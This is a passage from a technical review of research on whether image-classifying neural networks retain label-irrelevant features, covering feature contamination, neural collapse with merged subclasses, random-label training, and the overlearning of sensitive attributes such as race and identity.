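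This cannot be explained away as a missing baseline, since the researchers followed the readout over the course of training. But the two experiments differ in several ways that could account for the opposite results:

- **What the pixels already offer.** A probe could read colour perfectly from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, so training had no room to improve it. The position of an object against a cluttered background is hard to read until a network has separated the object from its surroundings, and categorisation gives it a reason to learn this.
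- **The number of classes.** Seven classes allow direct pushes along 6 directions. The standard ImageNet collection of photographs, which the object network learned from, has 1,000 classes and allows up to 999, so its labels can shape far more of the representation.
- **Whether the properties are truly irrelevant.** In ordinary photographs, size, position and viewing angle may be correlated with the kind of object. The test images broke such links, but the training photographs need not have done so.

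Recordings in monkeys give some support for the first difference. The ventral visual stream, the brain pathway that supports object recognition, runs from an early area called V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. For objects on complex backgrounds, Yamins and his colleagues could read position better from inferior temporal cortex than from V4 or a model of V1. For simple striped patches the order reversed, and the V1 model did best. Position can therefore be easy to read in one set of images and hard in another. But this comparison concerns a fixed set of brain areas, and it does not establish that clutter caused the improvement in the network.

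The shapes in Trifeature also appeared at random positions, but Hermann and Lampinen did not probe for position, so the two studies have no irrelevant feature in common. Probing a shape-trained network for position, first on plain backgrounds and then on cluttered ones, would distinguish between the explanations much better than comparing the published results.

Variation in the training images may also help preserve irrelevant features. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) used images from a 3D graphics engine to train some networks on spatial properties and others on categories. The two groups developed very similar representations, especially in their early and middle layers. The paper attributes part of this similarity to variation in properties that were not training targets. A network trained on images of objects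 at many positions may have to handle position somehow, even if its labels only name the objects.

But variation in a feature can also lead a network to weaken it. If red and blue squares appear in training, the loss is lower when the network gives them the same output, so training pushes the network to cancel colour. If every object is red, there is no such pressure. Variation may therefore lead a network to compute a hard property such as position and to weaken an easy one such as colour. Similarity between two networks does not show whether variation led them to compute a particular feature or to weaken it.

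The choice of measure can also make findings appear to conflict. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* includes a study of human visual cortex with images that separated shape from category. From early to later areas, the match between brain activity and a model of shape fell from 18% to 10%, while the match with a model of category rose from −6% to 40%. These figures come from comparing patterns of similarity, not from decoding, so shape could account for a smaller share of the similarities and still be easy to decode, as with the faint colour neuron discussed earlier.

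### Does training compress irrelevant information away?

Hermann and Lampinen cite Saxe and colleagues as opponents of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's compression theory. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because information is awkward to measure in a network without noise.

The mutual information between colour and a layer is how much knowing the layer's activations reduces uncertainty about colour, in bits. If two colours are equally common, the maximum is 1 bit. In a noise-free network, the mutual information stays at 1 bit as long as no red object and blue object produce exactly the same activations, however similar the activations are, so almost nothing would count as compression by this measure. Sorting activations into bins and recording only the bin makes the measure more responsive, but the result then depends on the choice of bins and the activation function.

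Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 0.3 for red squares and 0.4 for blue squares. A tanh neuron outputs 0.291 and 0.380, which fall into different bins if each bin is 0.05 wide. If training multiplies the weights by ten, the sums become 3 and 4. The tanh outputs are then 0.995 and 0.999, which fall into the same bin, so the measured information about colour drops from 1 bit to 0. A ReLU neuron outputs 3 and 4, and its measured information stays at 1 bit. The tanh neuron would lose the same information about shape if the two sums belonged to a square and a circle, so this kind of compression is not specific to irrelevant features. A sufficiently precise linear probe could also still tell 0.995 and 0.999 apart.

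Hermann and Lampinen's decoding results avoid this problem because they compare features within the same network. Training made the target easier to decode and the other features harder to decode, but it did not erase them. This is evidence against the strong claim that training discards everything the task does not need. Longer training might weaken these features further, since the last-layer vectors of one class can eventually shrink towards a single point (neural collapse). Hermann and Lampinen kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy, which was not necessarily the last one.

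### Style in the leftover directions

If networks keep irrelevant features in directions that don't affect the output, we should be able to find those directions in large networks too. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) come close to testing this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They examined how pretrained vision models represent content, such as the objects in a scene and their layout, and style, such as texture and colour palette. Their training images were 800 photographs, each rendered in 800 artistic styles.

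For each model, they multiplied the representation from the layer before the output by an invertible matrix Q. They split the result into a content block, a style block and a residual block for everything else. They trained Q to place versions of the same scene close together in the content block and images in the same style close together in the style block. They kept the vision model frozen.

In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, a new image's neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block. Its neighbours in the content block were 5.3 times as likely to share its content as those in the style block. Both ratios were close to 1 when Q could only reorder neurons, so the same neurons carried both kinds of information. The ratios also stayed close to 1 when the researchers shuffled the labels before training Q, so the separation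 is unlikely to be an artefact of Q's flexibility. In ResNets, however, style was hard to retrieve from any block. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that is harder to separate linearly.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained Q to separate an image's content from its category, using handwritten digits in 100 styles, and gave it no information about style. An image's nearest neighbour shared its style 19.4% of the time in the residual block, 14.1% in the content block and 15.2% in the category block. With 100 equally common styles, a random neighbour would match about 1% of the time. All three blocks therefore contained information about style, which was somewhat easier to retrieve from the residual block.

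This is weaker evidence about irrelevant features than it may seem. Q is invertible and discards nothing, so any style information in the layer has to end up in some block. The researchers left style out of Q's training, but they did not show that style was irrelevant to the vision model's training labels. Texture and colour can help identify objects in photographs. The result also lacks an untrained baseline, so it cannot show what training did to style.

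A network can still use a feature that falls in the residual. Saha and colleagues applied the same method to ten recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. These networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report one or the other, depending on a cue. Removing the motion block cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% but left accuracy on colour at 84%. Removing the residual block reduced both to about 72%, so the residual contained or supported information that the networks used in their answers.

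## How gradient descent can add an irrelevant feature

Training can also strengthen a network's response to a feature that is independent of the label. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved that this effect, which they call feature contamination, occurs in a small ReLU network. As a neuron learns a feature that predicts the label, it also gains weight on features that are uncorrelated with the label.

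### The data and the network

In their model, each input is a sum of features. A feature is a fixed direction m_j of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and its value z_j is a random number between 0 and 1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Core features carry the sign of the label, and background features do not:

x = Σ_core y·z_j·m_j + Σ_background z_j·m_j

The values are independent of one another and of the label. In a shape task, a core feature might be an edge pattern that is positive for squares and negative for circles, and a background feature might be the brightness of the canvas. The core features are enough to predict the label perfectly. Because the directions are orthogonal, a linear map could also remove the background features from the input.

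The network has one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output score:

h(x) = Σ_k a_k · max(0, w_k·x)

Each output weight a_k is set randomly to +1/m or −1/m and stays fixed, so gradient descent changes only the hidden weights w_k. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), is zero once the score h(x) has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. Training also includes weight decay. Each step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising a training set.

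### Why the pushes do not cancel

If a neuron has a positive output weight, a larger activation raises the score, which helps on examples labelled +1 and hurts on examples labelled −1. Gradient descent therefore adds a small multiple of each +1 example to the neuron's weights and subtracts a small multiple of each −1 example. This happens only when the neuron fires on the example, because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero passes no gradient back.

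The core part of a −1 example already has a minus sign, so subtracting the example pushes the core weights up. Both classes thus push the core weights in the same direction. The background part has the same sign in both classes, so +1 examples push the background weights up and −1 examples push them down. For background feature j, the average push is

push_j ∝ E[ (1[y = y_pos] − 1[y = y_neg]) · 1[w·x ≥ 0] · z_j ]

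Here y_pos is the label that the neuron's output weight favours, y_neg is the other label, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The exact gradient also leaves out examples whose loss is zero, but there are hardly any of these early in training.

When there are many features, each one has little influence on whether the neuron fires, so the push on a background feature is roughly half the difference between the neuron's firing rates for the two classes, times the feature's mean value. For a core feature, the formula uses the sum of the firing rates instead of their difference. For example, if the neuron fires for 90% of its own class and 10% of the other, and both features have a mean value of 0.5, the push is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.2 on the background feature and 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.25 on the core feature.

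| Neuron | Firing rate, own class | Firing rate, other class | Core push | Background push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ReLU, strong preference | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| ReLU, fires for one class only | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A neuron that fires for only one class learns only from examples of that class. Background features appear in those examples as reliably as core features do, so gradient descent updates the neuron's weights for both in the same way. A linear neuron learns from every example, so the updates to its background weights from the two classes cancel.

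Training produces the preference for one class. Random initial weights make some neurons respond slightly more to the class that their output weight favours. As the core weights grow, examples of that class produce larger weighted sums and examples of the other class smaller ones, which widens the gap between a neuron's firing rates for the two classes. Zhang and colleagues call this gap activation asymmetry. As it widens, gradient descent pushes harder on the background weights. Weight decay limits these weights but cannot remove them while the push continues.

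### The four theorems

Zhang and colleagues turn this argument into four theorems:

- Theorem 4.1: after enough training steps, a fixed fraction of the neurons fire for almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other.
- Theorem 4.2: in a fixed fraction of the neurons, the total weight on core features reaches a substantial size, with the sign of the neuron's class. The total weight on background features is positive and of similar size, up to logarithmic factors.
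- Theorem 4.3: the loss on new data like the training data approaches zero, but the loss stays high when the background values come from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1.
- Theorem 4.4: if the network is linear, its background weights stay about as small as they were at random initialisation.

These results apply to networks with very many features and hold with high probability over the random starting weights. They also assume small steps, large batches, a limit on the strength of weight decay, and somewhat more core features than background features. They do not predict how much contamination a particular image classifier will have.

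### Effects on readability and accuracy

Suppose a neuron that favours +1 has weights of 1 on a core feature and 0.8 on a background feature, the same ratio as the pushes in the worked example. If the core feature contributes 0.5, the neuron's activation is 0.5 + 0.8b, where b is the background value. The activation rises from 0.5 to 1.3 as b goes from 0 to 1, so a linear probe can estimate b from it. If the core feature also varies, the probe can only separate the two features by using other neurons that combine them in different proportions.

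However, a probe might already have been able to read b before training, when the weights were random. Zhang and colleagues' theorems are about weights and losses, so they do not show that training makes background features easier to read. Training could even make the two features harder to separate if it gave every neuron nearly the same mixture of them.

The network's output also depends on the background feature. A second neuron, which favours −1, has weight −1 on the core feature and 0.8 on the background feature, and the score is the first neuron's activation minus the second's. With b = 0, a +1 example whose core value is 0.5 gets a score of 0.5, and the matching −1 example gets −0.5. With b = 0.5, the scores are 0.9 and −0.9. The background feature carries no information about the label, but it moves each score further in the correct direction. This lowers the hinge loss, so gradient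 descent can add the feature. In a linear network, the background parts of the two neurons would cancel in the score, so adding them would not help.

The benefit disappears when the background shifts. If b becomes −0.5, the first neuron's activation on the +1 example falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If b becomes −0.7, the weighted sum is negative and the neuron outputs zero, so the network loses the core signal as well.

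### Features that average to zero

The theorems assume that background values lie between 0 and 1, so every background feature has a positive mean. In the gradient formula, the push is half the difference in firing rates times the feature's mean. This suggests that a centred feature, one that is positive as often and as strongly as it is negative, would get no push, however selective the neuron is. (This derivation is not from the paper.)

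This is only true to first order, because it ignores the feature's own effect on whether the neuron fires. If the neuron already has a small weight b on the feature, the push gains a second term:

½ (f₊ − f₋) · b · E[z²]

Here f₊ measures how often the rest of the neuron's weighted sum falls close to zero in the neuron's own class, and f₋ measures the same for the other class. The term can strengthen or weaken an existing weight, but it does not favour either sign. If the weighted sums of the two classes mirror each other around zero, f₊ equals f₋ and the term vanishes.

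Suppose half the objects are red and half are blue. One input is 1 for red objects and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for blue objects and 0 otherwise. Both inputs have a mean of 0.5, so the neuron with firing rates of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a push of 0.2 on each weight. These equal changes don't help a probe tell red from blue. If 80% of the objects are red and 20% are blue, the pushes are 0.32 and 0.08, and the neuron begins to respond differently to the two colours.

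Contamination is therefore compatible with the suppression that Hermann and Lampinen found, since their images combined shapes and colours evenly. But pixels do not code colour this neatly. Centring the inputs also would not rule out contamination in a deep network, because ReLU activations are never negative, so the features that one layer passes to the next usually have positive means again.

### Evidence from trained networks

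Zhang and colleagues simulated their model with 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 hidden neurons. The loss on data like the training data quickly approached zero, while the loss on shifted data stayed high. The gap between firing rates widened, and the weights on both core and background features grew. The background weights did not grow in a linear network. ReLU networks also learned the background features when trained to output the values of the core features instead of a class, so the effect does not require class labels.

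A further simulation relaxed several assumptions at once. The core features of the two classes lay at different distances from the origin, so no linear rule could separate them. Both layers were trainable and had biases, and AdamW, a version of Adam, replaced plain gradient descent. Background weights grew with all four activation functions tested: ReLU, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), sigmoid and tanh. For the smooth functions, the slope of the activation function takes the place of the firing rate, so an asymmetry can arise even if a neuron never switches off completely.

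The evidence from deep networks is less direct. In one test, the researchers padded photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with brick-red pixels that were uncorrelated with the class. They trained one ResNet-32 on the padded images and another on the originals, then produced pictures of what the filters in the 31st layer responded to. The two sets of pictures differed visibly in colour. The researchers take this as evidence of contamination, but they did not report a probe or any other numerical measure of the difference. If every image had the same red padding, there was also no variation for a probe to detect. The result would then show that filters respond to a constant background, but it would not show that a network encodes the colour of an object.

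In the early blocks of a ResNet-50, activation asymmetry was absent at random initialisation and present after training. In the later blocks, and in every block of a vision transformer, it was present from the start. Random layers can thus have the asymmetry that gradient descent requires, so finding asymmetry in a trained network does not show that training produced it. However, a measure of how much neurons favour particular classes rose with training in both architectures.

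Zhang and colleagues trained networks to imitate the representations of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They suggest that contamination helps to explain why the imitators did worse than CLIP on shifted versions of the ImageNet task, such as sketches and unusual views of objects. On ImageNet itself, linear classifiers reached 70.37% accuracy with a CLIP ResNet-50 and 69.85% with its imitator. On five shifted versions, they averaged 39.42% with CLIP and 31.63% with the imitator. The imitator learned only from ImageNet images, so contamination by features of those images is a plausible cause. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of contamination, and a network that matches CLIP on one set of images could differ from it on others for many reasons.

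Independent tests of feature contamination are hard to find, and related theory often covers features that do predict the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows that when a simple correlated shortcut is available, a network can fail to learn the true exclusive-or rule from an amount of data that would normally be enough. Because the shortcut helps predict the label, this result neither supports nor contradicts feature contamination.

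### A conjecture about pre-training

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that robust models such as CLIP keep irrelevant features, even if contamination harms accuracy on shifted data. They suggest that training on sufficiently diverse data makes these features linear in the representation, so they no longer interfere with the features that predict the class.

They tested the idea on PACS, a collection of images in seven categories and four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They used linear probes to identify an image's style from the representations of two CLIP models and a ResNet-50 trained on every style except sketches. The accuracy column shows how accurately each model classified sketches by category.

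| Model | Probe error on style | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vision transformer | 0.06% | 91.59% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.19% | 85.67% |
| ResNet-50 trained on PACS | 1.02% | 76.47% |

The models from which style was easiest to read were also the most accurate on the unfamiliar style, so robustness does not require erasing style. But a probe could identify the style about 99% of the time even from the least robust model. The CLIP models had also learned from far more data, and from captions, which may mention that a picture is a sketch or a cartoon, so style may have been relevant to CLIP's training task. The comparison is consistent with the conjecture, but it cannot separate the effect of diverse images from that of captions.

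*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025), a later theoretical paper with the same lead author, offers a reason why varied training might preserve more features. It analyses learners that prefer simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. On a single task, a learner that minimises total degree never gains from first recovering all the variables that generated the data, because some may be irrelevant to the task. With many tasks, one shared representation can make each task simpler, and the learner gains from recovering the variables once the total reduction in degree across tasks exceeds the square of the number of variables.

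Feature contamination adds features that the task does not need. For a single task, the 2025 result seems to count against this, but it assumes that the learner finds the simplest solution, whereas contamination arises from the path that gradient descent takes.

### Training on random labels

A network can also pick up irrelevant features by memorising individual examples. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2023) analyses this for models whose hidden features stay fixed. How strongly these models memorise a feature uncorrelated with the task depends on how sensitive they are to single training examples and on how similar the feature alone looks to the whole input. Memorisation weakens as the model generalises better. Feature contamination occurs even when every training step uses fresh examples, so it does not need memorisation.

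*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks can memorise a training set perfectly even when its labels are random. No property of the images predicts such labels in general, so every feature is irrelevant in the statistical sense. But the network still needs features to tell the training images apart. For example, a training set might contain a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle, each with a random yes-or-no label. Only 4 of the 16 possible labellings can be reproduced without colour: all yes, all no, and the two that separate squares from circles. The network must encode colour to fit any of the other 12.

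*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) shows which features the first layer's weights pick up in this setting. It compares two covariance matrices, one describing the directions in which the inputs vary and the other the directions in which the neurons' weights vary. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the initial weights favour no direction, training on random labels leaves the two matrices with matching principal directions. The proof relies on symmetry, because nothing in the data, the initial weights or gradient descent could favour any other set of directions.

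An untrained layer passes this test trivially because its weights vary equally in all directions, so the evidence of learning is that the variance becomes unequal. In simulations, the weights varied more along directions in which the inputs varied more, except that they varied less again along the directions of largest input variance. Maennel and colleagues suggest, without proof, that directions with large variance learn faster but that training limits the largest so that they do not dominate the rest. In their theorem, training changes the spread of the weights but their average remains zero, which agrees with the derivation for centred features.

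The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either random or real labels. To explain this, Maennel and colleagues argue that even real labels are nearly random for a first-layer filter, because it processes only patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which reveal almost nothing about what a photograph shows. Early layers may therefore learn the main kinds of variation in images whether or not the labels depend on them.

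Networks that had first trained on random labels usually learned new images faster than networks starting from scratch, even after the researchers rescaled the weights to their original size. The researchers reproduced this benefit in a small convolutional network by computing starting weights directly from the variation in the images, without labels. After 100 training steps, test accuracy was 40% when all three convolutional layers started from the computed weights and 31% when they started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, it was 56% and 53%, respectively.

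Random-label training sometimes slowed later learning instead. In those cases, neurons in the later layers had become so specialised that many stopped firing when the network moved to new images, and so could not encode anything. Wider layers reduced the problem.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained VGG-11, a network with eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet and extracted the main spatial patterns in its filters. Every layer from the second upwards had much the same patterns, which also appeared with other filter sizes and image collections. Training on random labels produced the same patterns, slightly distorted, so the labels had little influence on them.

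This evidence covers only part of the network. The spatial patterns describe how a filter weighs neighbouring positions, but not how it combines the channels of the layer below. Guth and Ménard cite earlier work in which networks with frozen random spatial filters performed about as well as fully trained ones. Neither they nor Maennel and colleagues probed for a specific feature such as colour. A direct test would be to train the same architecture on Trifeature images, once with shape labels and once with random labels, and compare how well a probe reads colour from each trained network and from the untrained one.

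## Features computed on the way to the label

A network may also encode a feature because it uses that feature to compute the label. Suppose one class contains airplanes and dogs. These have little in common visually, so no single pattern identifies the class. The network can use one neuron that detects airplanes and another that detects dogs, and add their activations to get the class score. An airplane gives the two neurons activations of (1, 0) and a dog gives (0, 1). The score is 1 in both cases, but a probe on the two neurons can tell dogs from airplanes.

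Here, "dog" is a subcategory of the label. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss in two to show exactly what the merged label omits. Suppose a network gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "airplane". With separate labels, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.6, or 0.511. With the two labels merged, the combined class gets a probability of 0.8 and the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.223. The remaining 0.288 is the part of the loss that comes from confusing dogs with airplanes, and training on merged labels leaves it out.

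Training on the merged label does not penalise the distinction either, because the distinction does not affect the score. But a later layer could keep only the sum of the two activations, which would remove the distinction before the output.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which the last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards a single point late in training. The class means also spread out until every pair is equally far apart. If the collapse were complete, airplanes and dogs that share a label would have identical last-layer vectors, and no probe could separate them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that a network that maps each class to one code word does not preserve the information in the data.

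The usual measure of the shrinkage compares variation within classes to variation between them:

NC₁ = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

C is the number of classes. Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, averaged over classes, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is nonzero.

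NC₁ can approach zero while subclasses remain separable. Suppose airplanes and dogs share one label, and cats and ships share the other. A neuron's average activation is 1.01 for airplanes, 0.99 for dogs, −0.99 for cats and −1.01 for ships, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each kind of object. The variance within a class is 0.01² + 0.001², the variance between classes is 1, and NC₁ is about 0.00005. Yet a threshold at 1 separates airplanes from dogs almost perfectly, because each average lies ten standard deviations from it. If training makes the gaps between subclasses and the standard deviations ten times smaller, NC₁ falls by a factor of 100 and the threshold works as well as before.

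The pseudo-inverse also excludes from NC₁ any variation, however large, along directions in which the class means do not differ, because Σ_B† is zero along those directions. With five labels, the class means differ in at most 4 directions, while the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 units. A low NC₁ therefore cannot rule out subclass structure in the other 508 directions.

Collapse is also often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the 2020 measurements, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC₁ on two image and two text collections, with three random seeds each, and found that it did not approach zero on any of them, even after more than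 three times the usual number of training steps.

### Ten classes from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether differences between subclasses remain after collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck. They trained ResNet-18 on the five merged labels with every combination of three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and three weight decays (0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005). Six of the nine combinations reached zero training error, two came within 0.5%, and the one with the largest learning rate and weight decay did worse.

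The researchers then computed the average squared distance between the last-layer vectors of each pair of original classes. If only the labels mattered, an airplane would end up as close to a dog as to another airplane. In the run they present in most detail (learning rate 0.1, weight decay 0.0005), distances within each original class shrank before distances between original classes that shared a label. At the end of training, when the network made no errors on the training set, two airplanes were still clearly closer on average than an airplane and a dog. NC₁ had meanwhile fallen, as neural collapse predicts.

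The structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data, a long run by normal standards, but the subclasses might still merge with more training. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) analyses how within-class variance changes independently of whether the training loss has converged, so the representation may still be changing after the loss curve flattens.

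Yang and colleagues measured how much of the original classification remained by trying to recover it without the original labels. They reduced the last-layer vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together, and split each merged class into two clusters. They then trained a linear probe on the full vectors to predict the clusters and tested it on new images. Because the clusters had no class labels, they tried every way of matching clusters to classes and reported the best result. The probe's accuracy on the ten original classes was above 93%, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

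If a layer encoded only the merged label, the probe's accuracy would be at most 50%. To reach 93% on ten classes, the probe must have picked the right member of the pair at least 93% of the time when it had the right pair. The clustering step makes the result stronger than an ordinary probe result, because a probe trained on the original labels could pick out a direction with little variation among many larger ones, but clustering finds the subclasses only if they account for much of the variation within the class.

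Yang and colleagues did not report the same test on an untrained ResNet-18. Airplanes tend to have sky behind them and dogs do not, so an untrained network might already separate many of these pairs. It is unlikely to match a fully trained classifier, but without this baseline we don't know how much training improved the separation.

### Which subclasses stay apart

The researchers had paired the classes by index number, which has no special meaning. As a control, they shuffled the classes before merging them and found the same pattern. Merging similar classes gave a different result. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 official groups of five, such as aquatic mammals. When ResNet-18 learned only these groups, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. The subclasses separated much better when the researchers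 assigned the 100 classes to 20 groups at random.

We would expect this if a network builds separate detectors only when it needs them, since one detector for two wheels and handlebars can cover both bicycles and motorcycles. But bicycles and motorcycles also look alike, so even a random layer would place them close together. In simulations, Yang and colleagues drew points from eight clusters, merged the clusters into four labels and trained a small network. Merged clusters stayed further apart when their centres were further apart in the input and when the input or the hidden layer had more dimensions. Weight decay made no difference. These results fit both explanations, because a network is also more likely to need separate detectors for inputs that differ more.

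In another experiment, the researchers randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, so the network could learn the split only by memorising it. The representations first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and traces of those classes remained at the end of training. The input's structure affected the last layer both when the labels were too coarse and when they were too fine.

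Learning merged labels does not always produce separate subclasses, though. DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18, but in VGG-18, the representations of airplanes and dogs moved together almost as soon as each class formed and became indistinguishable. VGG-18 may still have separated them in earlier layers, since the comparison covered only the last one.

*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports a similar structure on a much larger scale, in a model trained on images of organisms from 952,000 classes. Variation within species survived extensive training, in directions orthogonal to the differences between species. One proposed reason is that theories of collapse usually assume fewer classes than dimensions and equal numbers of examples per class, and these data meet neither condition. NC₁ would not detect the variation in these orthogonal directions.

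### Separate or averaged detectors

Many mathematical accounts of neural collapse assume that training can place each last-layer vector anywhere, regardless of the input, so these accounts cannot be used to predict which subclasses remain distinct. Yang and colleagues therefore analysed a network with one hidden layer trained on four Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres, two clusters per label. They proved that after a certain amount of training, two examples from the same cluster have much more similar hidden representations than two examples from different clusters with the same label.

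The proof depends on the activation function, which is z³/3 for small z. Let ζ be a neuron's response to the centre of a cluster labelled +1. The gradient includes the slope of the activation function, ζ², so ζ grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Ignoring noise, its value at time t is

ζ(t) = 1 / (1/ζ(0) − t)

in suitable units of time. Suppose random initial weights give a neuron a response of 0.1 to airplanes and 0.05 to dogs. At t = 8, the responses are 0.5 and 0.083. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to 6, and cubing makes the ratio of the activations 216. Gradient descent has turned a small random preference into an airplane detector, although both classes have the same label.

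The theorem requires far more input dimensions than training examples. It covers an early stage of training, when the responses are still small, so it does not show that the separation survives collapse. The clusters are already separate in the input, and the theorem does not compare the trained layer with a random one.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, found the opposite result in a similar set-up. They also studied orthogonal clusters with merged labels, but used ReLU neurons and much smaller initial weights. They proved that each neuron's weight vector approaches the sum of all the cluster centres in its class, so the neuron responds almost equally to airplanes and dogs. When the network was instead trained to identify the cluster, each neuron learned one cluster centre.

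The formulas suggest why the results differ. A ReLU neuron that fires has a slope of 1 however strongly it responds, so airplanes and dogs have the same effect on its training. Responses of 0.1 and 0.05 that both grow by 1 become 1.1 and 1.05, so the initial preference hardly matters. But the theorem of Li and colleagues only limits the remaining difference between subclasses and does not show that it is zero. A probe can detect a small difference if it is consistent.

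For their test on photographs, they took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained its last two layers, either on the ten classes or on two labels that each merged five classes. With two labels, the neurons' weights aligned about equally with all five classes in their group, while with ten labels they aligned mainly with one class. This does not contradict the ResNet-18 result of Yang and colleagues, because the layers below had not learned from the merged labels.

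*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) considers a third case, in which any two inputs with the same label are positively correlated. Bicycles and motorcycles might fit this, but a class made of orthogonal clusters does not. So how far subclasses collapse may depend on the geometry of the data as well as on the neurons and their starting weights.

### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, looked for private information in networks trained on simpler tasks. They could read race from the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify faces by gender, and from another network they could read which of 500 people a picture showed. They call this overlearning. Their probe was a network with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, so the results do not show that a linear probe could read these attributes.

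The table gives the accuracy of these readouts in per cent. "Guess" means always choosing the most common value. The last two columns show results after the researchers tried to remove the attribute during training.

| Data | Label | Attribute | Guess | Normal training | Adversarial censoring | Information censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, faces | gender | race | 42.52 | 62.18 | 53.28 | 53.30 |
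| FaceScrub, faces | gender | identity | 1.42 | 33.65 | 30.23 | 10.61 |
| Places365, scenes | indoor or outdoor | type of scene | 1.37 | 31.03 | 12.56 | 2.29 |
| Health records | mortality index above zero | age group | 16.00 | 32.52 | 32.00 | 26.60 |
| Twitter posts | author's age | author | 6.93 | 38.46 | 34.27 | – |
| Yelp reviews | review score | author | 15.88 | 33.09 | 27.32 | – |
| PIPA, heads in photos | identity | same photo or not | 68.50 | 87.95 | 69.96 | 82.02 |

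Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. A probe predicted race with 61.95% accuracy after training on White faces only, 61.99% after Black faces, 60.85% after Asian faces and 60.81% after Indian faces. Accuracy was almost the same, 62.18%, for a network trained on all the races, so a probe could predict race from a gender classifier even without racial variation in the classifier's training data.

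This could mean that learning gender builds general face detectors that also respond to race. But layers with random weights also preserve differences in colour, and skin colour alone might account for much of the 62%. Song and Shmatikov did not probe an untrained network, so although the experiment shows that the layer encodes race, it doesn't show whether the network learned to do so in training. The networks for Places365 and PIPA also began with convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, and those layers could already have distinguished many scenes.

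Another experiment comes closer to a comparison with an untrained baseline. The researchers attached new upper layers to each trained network's convolutional layers, trained the combined network to predict the sensitive attribute from a small set of examples, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same examples. Starting from the gender classifier improved accuracy on identity by 7 to 15 percentage points, but accuracy on race by only 0.3 to 4.7 points. On health records, the difference ranged from −1.2 to +0.4 points. Learning gender seems to have helped more with identity than with race, although the gains fluctuated as the number of examples changed.

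### Which attributes were independent of the label

Song and Shmatikov say the attributes are uncorrelated with the labels and are neither finer nor coarser versions of them. They contrast their work with Huh, Agrawal and Efros's *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), which found that networks trained on coarse classes can also distinguish subsets of those classes. That study grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones, according to *Grafit* (2021).

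Each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, so identity determines gender. Scene type likewise determines whether a scene is indoors or outdoors. Both are the same kind of feature as "dog" in "airplane or dog". As evidence of independence, Song and Shmatikov report Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, as 0.044 for identity and 0.052 for scene type. These figures are hard to accept as such evidence because, by the standard formula, V equals 1 whenever an attribute determines a two-valued label.

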